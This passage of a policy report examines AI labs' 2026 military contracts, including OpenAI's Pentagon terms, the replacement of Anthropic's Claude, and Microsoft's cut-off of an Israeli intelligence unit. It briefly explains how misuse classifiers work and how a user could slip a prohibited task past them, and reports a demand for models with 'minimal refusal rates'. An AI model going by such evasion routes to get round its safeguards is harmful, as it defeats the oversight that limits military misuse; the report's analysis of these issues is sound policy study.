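She had promised a fuller explanation of the contract, but then told a questioner that she wasn't "obligated to share contract language". The protest changed some of the agreement's wording within days, but it did not stop the deal or lead OpenAI to publish the contract.

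### Which side prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use

OpenAI says it doesn't rely on wording alone, because it also keeps its own technical safeguards and staff in place.

Cloud-only deployment keeps the model in a data centre, so it can't run on board a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Relying on a radio link is a real obstacle, because an enemy can jam it and it adds delay. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon whenever the link worked. The restriction also doesn't cover OpenAI's downloadable models, which a Pentagon drone-swarm trial was reportedly using.

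OpenAI checks for misuse with classifiers, programs that look for signs of a prohibited use. They should work best when a single request reveals what the user is doing, but an analyst who asks the model to merge two tables of phone locations might never mention whose phones they are. In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "will incorporate technical guardrails", so some guardrails may not yet have been working ten weeks after it signed the contract.

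The Intercept reported that the contract document of 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The released clause describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI told Amnesty that embedded staff would also provide oversight. An engineer might find it hard to do both, since reporting a headquarters for misusing the model could end a good working relationship with the people there. The contract's redacted section on oversight may address this problem.

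OpenAI's classifier could block an analysis of purchased location data even though the Pentagon's lawyers consider the analysis lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman finds nothing in the published terms that settles which provision controls. The analysis would probably stay blocked at first, because OpenAI runs the classifier, but the Pentagon could then demand a change or move the work to another supplier.

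Altman seems to see the relationship much the same way. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees at a meeting in early March. He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he's right, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only while its models are good enough for the government to put up with the annoyance.

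Blocking a lawful use became riskier in September, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that openly training a model to refuse lawful military tasks could make its developer a supply-chain risk. The same reasoning might apply to a filter that blocks such tasks. OpenAI could answer that the Pentagon had agreed to its filters, but it had also once agreed to Anthropic's two limits.

OpenAI's language about breaches has also softened. In February it said it could terminate the contract. In its letter to Amnesty it said it would "work with the Department to remediate" any violation it found.

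### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A contract document released through The Intercept's lawsuit raises doubts about how firmly OpenAI controls what its military models refuse. The document, labelled P00003, is an expanded version of the 2025 contract. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national-security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

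OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the released text was an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the language and "never agreed" to it, and that the Pentagon removed it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this document was the executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active"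 contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a superseded version had contained it.

The document is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. It is uncertain whether OpenAI agreed to supply one. Officials could have released and then confirmed the wrong draft through a clerical mistake, and OpenAI's denial is specific. An unredacted copy of what OpenAI signed on 6 February would show whether it agreed, but neither side gave The Intercept one.

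OpenAI could supply a model that rarely refuses requests and still run classifiers around it as a safeguard. Anthropic also advertised that its government models refused less when handling classified information, and a chatbot that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an intelligence analyst. But Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. If the model had few trained refusals, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the classifiers to enforce its red lines.

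### The principles of July and the policy of November

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for national-security work that it had developed with help from David Kris, a national-security expert. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and that the February restrictions are consistent with them.

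The principles are more precise than the red lines and in some ways more permissive. OpenAI says targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive military operations. Software that automates much of the targeting process will receive "heightened scrutiny". Human judgment over the use of force doesn't require a person to approve each action the system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about things like the type of target, the area and the time limit. A weapon that picks its own targets within those bounds could therefore be acceptable.

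In February OpenAI said publicly that nobody would use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July text is consistent with the contract but hard to reconcile with that statement. OpenAI resolved the difference by bringing its published principles closer to the contract.

The principles' surveillance protections are broader than the amended contract's, covering anyone within a government's jurisdiction, whereas the contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals", a category that normally leaves out foreign visitors. The principles also acknowledge that OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which weakens the company's February claim that it could verify for itself that nobody crossed its red lines.

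OpenAI added the principles to its usage policy on 20 November. The policy now bars all national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement use without the company's approval, and bans the development, procurement or use of weapons. This in a sense restores OpenAI's old default against military customers, but the company can grant exceptions to particular partners. Existing agreements still apply, including any permissions in them, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

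In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI defended its involvement by arguing that the use of AI in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable" and that the relevant question is how to limit the harm. Even if that is true, OpenAI still has to show that its involvement makes such use safer. Whether it does depends heavily on safeguards that outsiders can't inspect.

### OpenAI's limits beside Anthropic's

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's. How the agreements compare depends on whether one looks at their promises or at the means of enforcing them.

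| | Anthropic's contracts before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Who interprets the limit first | The Pentagon, reading words agreed with Anthropic | The Pentagon, largely reading the government's own laws and policies |
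| What the developer can see | Nothing once the Pentagon has installed the model | Enough to check compliance, according to OpenAI |
| How the developer can block a use | Only through refusals trained in beforehand | Through filters it runs and updates, according to OpenAI |

Tillipman considers the main difference to be who interprets the limits, because OpenAI accepted limits that the government defines, while Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. Under either contract, the Pentagon would act on its own interpretation first. But Anthropic could at least argue about what the two parties had meant by "fully autonomous", while OpenAI would have to argue that the Pentagon had misread its own directive.

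A commander might send a drone over a battlefield for an hour and have a model in the cloud choose which tanks it attacks. Anthropic could have argued that this broke its contract, but would probably never have learned about the drone. OpenAI might well find out and could block the model's answers, but neither its contract nor its July principles would give it a clear reason to object.

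## Who replaced Anthropic, and how completely

The Pentagon began removing Claude from its classified networks in March 2026. Claude had been the only frontier model available on them, so the change of supplier is the most direct test so far of the replacement argument.

The Pentagon had a willing substitute before Anthropic gave its final refusal. A source told Axios that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was the lab that had told officials it was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a Defense official confirmed on 23 February that xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day.

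Neither side has published xAI's contract. Axios mentioned no restriction on surveillance or autonomous weapons in its reports, so xAI seems to have fully accepted the term that OpenAI and Google tried to qualify.

Once xAI had signed, Anthropic's refusal could no longer leave the Pentagon without a frontier model, but it could still affect how soon a replacement was working, how good it was, and what the Pentagon had to concede to get it.

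### The eight companies of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems.

| Company | What it mainly supplies | What is known of its terms |
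|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | "All lawful purposes", with published limits that mostly refer to existing law |
| Google | Gemini models | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose", with limits that probably don't bind the Pentagon |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok models | "All lawful use", with no reported limits |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Only the Pentagon's phrase, "lawful operational use" |
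| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Only the Pentagon's phrase |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | "Lawful use", in its own press release |
| Nvidia | Chips and downloadable models | Only the Pentagon's phrase |
| Reflection AI | Downloadable models, still in development | Only the Pentagon's phrase |

Not all of the Pentagon's eight agreements gave it a substitute for Claude. The cloud companies provide somewhere to run models, but analysing intelligence also requires a good model. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

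Some of the eight were still settling the details of their contracts on 1 May, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the unclassified GenAI.mil platform in five months. That figure shows that staff are trying AI, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers or cover classified work.

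Congress knew little more than the public. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use. She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether their terms were identical, how xAI's February contract differed from the May agreements, and whether any company had received terms the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. The answers would make it much easier to judge what Anthropic's refusal achieved.

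### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's order gave staff 180 days, until about the start of September, to stop using Anthropic's products. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) draws on Reuters interviews, conducted two weeks into that period, with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, most of whom spoke anonymously. Many did not want to give Claude up. One official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks they used to give Claude, such as searching large datasets. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and agents they had built to sift through data. Some users were "slow-rolling" the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

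These interviews probably overstate the resistance, because people who dislike an order are more likely to complain to a reporter. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". On 20 March, Marine Corps colonel Arlon Smith told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Palantir's Maven targeting platform (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

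Maven looked like the hardest place to replace Claude. Two people familiar with the platform told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers adjust the instructions for each automated step in a workflow until a particular model handles them reliably. If a replacement model formats its answers differently, the next step may fail.

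A new model also needs approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". The magazine also pointed out that each model fails in its own ways. An analyst who has learned when to distrust Claude's summaries has to learn this again for ChatGPT.

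The change was faster than Saunders expected, if the Pentagon's account is right. Emil Michael told journalists on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months ago" means at least two, Maven changed models within about four months of the order.

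Michael led the fight with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the transition sound easy. He also didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, and the last 10% may include the systems that are hardest to change. Even by his figures, the Pentagon narrowly missed its own deadline.

In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they link to for the latter claim date from March, so they don't contradict what Michael said in September. We can say with confidence only that most of the classified work had moved by the autumn.

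If Maven did move in four months, Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have shortened the approval process, perhaps through Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. The second possibility is more worrying, because a targeting system would then be running on a model that had undergone less testing than usual. Neither Michael nor Palantir has explained how they did it.

How soon a rival signs a contract after a lab refuses is a poor measure of how quickly the rival can take over. OpenAI was "not close" to a deal for classified work on 23 February, according to one of Axios' sources, but signed one four days later. Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for office work, took almost seven months, even though OpenAI was willing. OpenAI announced the addition on 9 February, and staff could first use ChatGPT there on 31 August, the day Grok also arrived, according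 to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

### How good the replacements were

In February an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). This is fairly good evidence, since the official was criticising Anthropic at the time. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

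By September Michael was saying the reverse. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He may be right, but the comparison is probably unfair. Anthropic could not update a model that the Pentagon was removing, so users were presumably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude from the winter. They might have preferred Claude if they had had that summer's version.

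Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil platform, which could not be connected to other software or to the official's inbox and did not let the official build agents. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, so the official would have had much the same complaint without the dispute, and the comparison is weak evidence that the Pentagon lost something by dropping Claude.

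No public test compares the models on the military's own tasks. Warren asked Hegseth what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. Until the Pentagon publishes results, the claim that the replacements are as good as Claude rests mainly on Michael's word.

### Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, parts of the government were trying to get a newer Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Most used it to find security flaws in their own systems.

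Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the users of Anthropic's Mythos. One of the sources said other parts of the department were using it too. Axios could not establish how the agency was using it. The White House was meanwhile negotiating access for civilian agencies. An administration official said that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The official explained that a department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid does not object to Anthropic's two limits.

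In May, Michael publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon was using Mythos. It was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government even as it hurried to leave Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor* reports that he insisted Anthropic would not become a Pentagon vendor again. He called the arrangement a "testing and evaluation period" and told an audience that Mythos was "a different product in some ways. Different probably than the company itself", according to Defense One (2026).

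That distinction is hard to maintain. The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might use its control over training to manipulate what its models do. If so, officials should be at least as nervous about letting an Anthropic model search the government's own software for weaknesses. Michael could reply that a supervised search for bugs is less risky than relying on a model in battle, because engineers can check each flaw before they patch it. That is reasonable, but it supports judging each use separately, whereas the designation excludes the whole company.

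For this one task, officials acted as though no other supplier would do. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that OpenAI was offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by late April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. But Michael still said in May that Mythos had particular capabilities for finding and patching flaws, Stone reported. The Pentagon made an exception to its ban because of a lead that may have lasted only a few months.

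Using Mythos to look for bugs in government software involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon and Anthropic could set aside their disagreement over those two limits. It doesn't show that the Pentagon accepted them. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government did improve. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on 2 September that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

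### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon needed its cooperation to get future versions of Claude. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this power, because it doesn't know who has copies and can't recall them. It can still sue someone who breaks the licence, if it finds out, and it can decline to publish its next model.

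Meta's experience with Llama shows that a licence can do little to prevent military use. Llama's terms banned such use, but on 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work, on an early version of the model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to stop it. The researchers' paper did not say whether the Chinese military had put ChatBIT into service, so the report is better evidence that the ban failed than that Llama strengthened the Chinese military.

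Three days later Meta announced its exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors. Meta had probably started work on it before the Reuters story, even though the timing suggests a reaction. The announcement named more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and Meta could hardly have arranged that over a weekend.

Whatever prompted the exception, there is an argument for it that doesn't apply to a closed model. The ban restrained only users willing to obey it. American agencies comply with licences, so it could keep Llama out of the Pentagon, but it couldn't keep the model out of a Chinese military laboratory. A company that doesn't want to support military work could still keep such a ban, and the Pentagon would then get no help from the company's engineers. But the company couldn't claim that the ban kept its model away from armies.

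Downloadable models appeal to the Pentagon because it can run them on its own computers and is free to modify their weights. The developer can't veto a use or switch the model off, which solves the problem Michael complained about with Anthropic. On the day of the May announcement, he said that using "open source" providers was "a new effort" for the department. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, plans to build such models in the United States. It had not released one to the public when Warren wrote in July, and she asked why the Pentagon had chosen it. Officials may have seen unreleased work, but in May the Pentagon was relying mostly on what Reflection would build.

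Downloadable models don't seem to have done much to replace Claude, since the models the Pentagon was testing in June came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If a downloadable model had been good enough, officials would have had little reason to spend February bargaining with Anthropic. Switching to one would also have been slow. Someone can download the files in an afternoon, but Palantir would still have had to rebuild Maven's workflows, and the Pentagon would still have had to approve the result. As downloadable models improve, closed labs can withhold less by refusing to supply their own, but in 2026 the gap between the two was still large enough to matter.

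### Supply, delay and terms

The Pentagon never went without a frontier model, which supports the claim that the state will get AI from someone. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Claude stayed in service during the phase-out and Anthropic had promised to keep it available. Nobody knows how the military would have coped if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude on the day it refused. The effect might have been serious, because Maven still depended on Claude and American forces were about to attack Iran.

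Replacing Claude took between four and seven months for most classified work, if Michael is right. Users reported losing time and abandoning tools. None described an operation that the military called off, and Claude was in use during the attack on Iran. So the delay inconvenienced analysts and programmers but probably did not help the people Anthropic's limits were meant to protect. A lab that refuses in order to prevent a particular use would have to withdraw its model much faster, which is what the Pentagon feared.

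The Pentagon mostly set the terms. All eight companies accepted lawful use as the standard, at least in the public announcement. Officials also used the dispute with Anthropic to get those terms. One acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. In May the New York Times reported that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in, according to a passage Warren quotes.

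Anthropic's refusal may still have helped OpenAI negotiate. The Pentagon badly needed a second supplier at the end of February, and within days it accepted OpenAI's amendment on purchased data. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon already had OpenAI and xAI, and reportedly got weaker wording. This pattern is consistent with a lab's bargaining power falling as the number of other suppliers rises. But the evidence is only two contracts, neither fully public, and the public backlash in March probably also helped OpenAI.

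The next lab to refuse will have less leverage. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, since any lab can fall behind. Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, is looking for "model agnostic" companies, whose products work with any lab's model. The Pentagon still depends on Palantir, which owns Maven and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins point out. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven much more easily than it can replace Maven itself. A frontier lab could regain the position Anthropic had in February only by building something its competitors can't yet match, as Anthropic briefly did with Mythos.

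## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after press reports that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the Guardian, this was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began in 2023. It is a rare example of a supplier enforcing its own terms against an army, though the case was mostly about storage, which is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

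### What the reporters found

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

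The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's engineers then helped build a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform, where the unit could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

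The leaked documents suggest Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of Israeli units use Azure, so the reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several others insisted the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

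Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known about any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source thought managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli military's spokesperson denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

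### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft had already investigated once, after the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found "no evidence" that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

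The recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers, so those gaps don't explain why the first review missed them. A better explanation is that Microsoft did not read the ministry's files and its own staff may not have told it everything. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters later investigated a claim that the Israeli subsidiary's managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

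The second review began on 15 August, nine days after the joint investigation appeared. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which searched Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Like the first review, this one did not examine the ministry's files. Within six weeks it had found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. This evidence supported parts of the Guardian's account.

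Both reviews used outside help, and neither looked at the customer's data. The second probably succeeded because the investigators knew what to look for. A large bill for storage in the Netherlands looks like ordinary business to anyone who hasn't been told that the storage may hold millions of phone calls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), writing that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

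Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not explicitly say that the unit had broken this rule, but according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the terms by storing the surveillance data. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted. The company relied on business records and press reports and did not listen to any recordings. A court might have required more evidence, but Microsoft did not need a court's approval to act.

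The ban was also broader than the limits American labs have sought from the Pentagon, because it covered civilians of any nationality. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans and did not restrict foreign intelligence. If Microsoft's terms had protected only Israelis, Unit 8200 could have kept recording Palestinians in Gaza without violating those terms.

### What stopped, what continued and where the data went

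Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit or list the services. Microsoft continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. The military had reportedly used translation, among other services, on intercepted calls.

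The military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would prevent the military from moving the surveillance to one of those, but the company would not answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

The unit may not have needed another subscription. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's report that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Dutch data centre and hastily moved it after the August article. Sources thought the unit might be moving the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's final report mentions only "public reporting" that the ministry planned to use a competitor's cloud.

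Israeli officials told local reporters that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that the military's capabilities had suffered "no damage". They had reason to play down the loss, but the timing makes their account plausible. Fifty days passed between the article and Microsoft's announcement, and for most of that time the unit knew that Microsoft was investigating.

Microsoft ended its part in storing the calls but probably did not end the surveillance. This is roughly what the replacement argument predicts for a product that several companies sell. One source told +972 Magazine that the unit could have bought its own servers for much less than it cost to move the data to Microsoft's.

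Amazon is the likely replacement. If it took the recordings under the Project Nimbus contract, which reportedly bars it from cutting off particular government bodies, it largely could not enforce its terms as Microsoft could. EFF, a digital-rights group, asked Amazon and Google how they were keeping their human-rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

### Protesters and sources

Employees had been protesting for more than a year through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. In April 2025 two of them disrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebrations, and the company fired both. In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual developer conference. In August protesters camped at the company's headquarters, and seven people occupied Smith's office until the police arrested them. Microsoft fired the two of the seven who still worked there, along with two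 other employees who had joined the camps, citing serious breaches of its policies and "significant safety concerns", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*.

The protests had some effect. Microsoft wrote that it had opened its first review in response to concerns from employees and the public. But the second review was already under way when protesters occupied Smith's office, so the sit-in can't have caused it. Investors had also pressed the company in July, when 60 of them with a combined $80 million in shares asked it to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools.

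The campaign lacked detailed evidence of what Unit 8200 was doing, which the reporters got from people inside Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence services. These people probably did more to bring about the September decision than the protesters, although the protests may have encouraged some of the sources to talk. Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that most of the military's contract was intact.

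Google's employees had more influence in 2018 because the company was afraid of losing them. Microsoft fired protesters and then did part of what they had asked for. A company can apparently punish people who campaign for a rule and still enforce that rule if it has other reasons to.

### What Microsoft found and changed in 2026

Microsoft continued to review its Israeli business after September. Globes reported in May 2026 that a team from headquarters had visited Israel and that the review had extended to other military units. Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft Israel, was leaving, and several managers in its governance department had already gone. Microsoft put the subsidiary under the temporary control of its French branch. The company declined to comment on the report, but Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also attributes Haimovich's departure to the review.

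Microsoft published its final report in June, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington's factual findings had not changed. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticises the report for omitting the departures in Israel and notes that nobody had examined the stored data. Microsoft therefore still can't confirm what data the unit kept on the company's servers, or whether officers used it to choose targets.

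Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, further checks when a conflict changes, and better guidance for staff. It also opened an anonymous channel where employees can report customers they think are misusing its technology. If the channel works, the company could learn about the next such project from its own engineers before the press reports it.

Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. An anonymous form would do little to help an employee who could go to prison for filling it in. Microsoft doesn't say whether clearance rules kept employees from telling headquarters about Unit 8200's activities. But The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Microsoft's investigators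 asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties.

The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Defence units had by then moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Human-rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch published a joint letter in *Palestine* (2025) urging the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. On 7 December 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, the Italian news aggregator Zazoom reported in *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026) that two organisations had asked the Dutch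 privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft.

### Why the same steps would be harder against the Pentagon

Outside reporting revealed misuse that Microsoft's own monitoring could not detect. This requires someone who knows about the misuse to talk to a reporter, and the supplier must be able to check the story. Microsoft could check because the data was in its own data centres and it billed the ministry for the space. Anthropic had no such records for Claude on classified networks, though OpenAI might be able to confirm a press report if it can see as much of its classified work as it says.

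Following up a press report was also safer for Microsoft than for Anthropic. Microsoft announced a formal investigation of its customer, switched off part of the service, and kept much of the business. A single reported question about the Maduro raid damaged Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon.

The contract also helped, because the ministry had bought Azure on standard commercial terms. Microsoft's own rules therefore applied, and Microsoft was the first to interpret them. The Israeli military says it follows international law. Under an "any lawful use" clause, that would have been a serious defence, and Microsoft would have had to argue about the law of surveillance in occupied territory instead of pointing to its terms. Microsoft seems to lack this advantage with the US government, since its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks is reportedly for "lawful operational use".

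Israel also had little power to punish Microsoft. It could take its business elsewhere, and partly did. But in 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, or less than $200 million a year, which is a small sum for a company of its size. Israel could not threaten Microsoft's sales to American agencies or their contractors, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

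European law gave Microsoft a further reason to stop. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the Israeli subsidiary's work had exposed the company to possible prosecution in Europe. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Microsoft may therefore have run a greater legal risk by continuing than by stopping, whereas a lab that supplies the Pentagon usually runs a greater legal risk by refusing.

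Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks technology companies have a duty to act as a check on state surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025), he warns that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies cut them off too readily. He suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. That might be a useful safeguard when the customer is a foreign army, but it would also give the government a say in whether a supplier may enforce its terms against the Pentagon.

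## Safety commitments that government demand has added

In most cases so far, a government customer wanted a lab to drop a limit. But governments have also asked labs to take more precautions. These requests suggest the hypothesis that governments want more protection against theft, accidents and misuse by other people, and fewer limits on what they do themselves.

| Measure | What officials wanted | Does it bind the labs? | Known result by 8 December 2026 |
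|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, from 2024 | Access to new models before release | No | Joint tests and some repaired flaws |
| Nuclear safeguards, from 2024 | Detection of weapons-related questions | No | A filter that Anthropic runs on Claude |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | A first look at models with strong hacking abilities | Not on paper | A review process with confidential terms |
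| Export directive, 12 June 2026 | No foreign access to two Anthropic models | Yes | Anthropic cut off every customer |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Safety teams, auditors and board reviews | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
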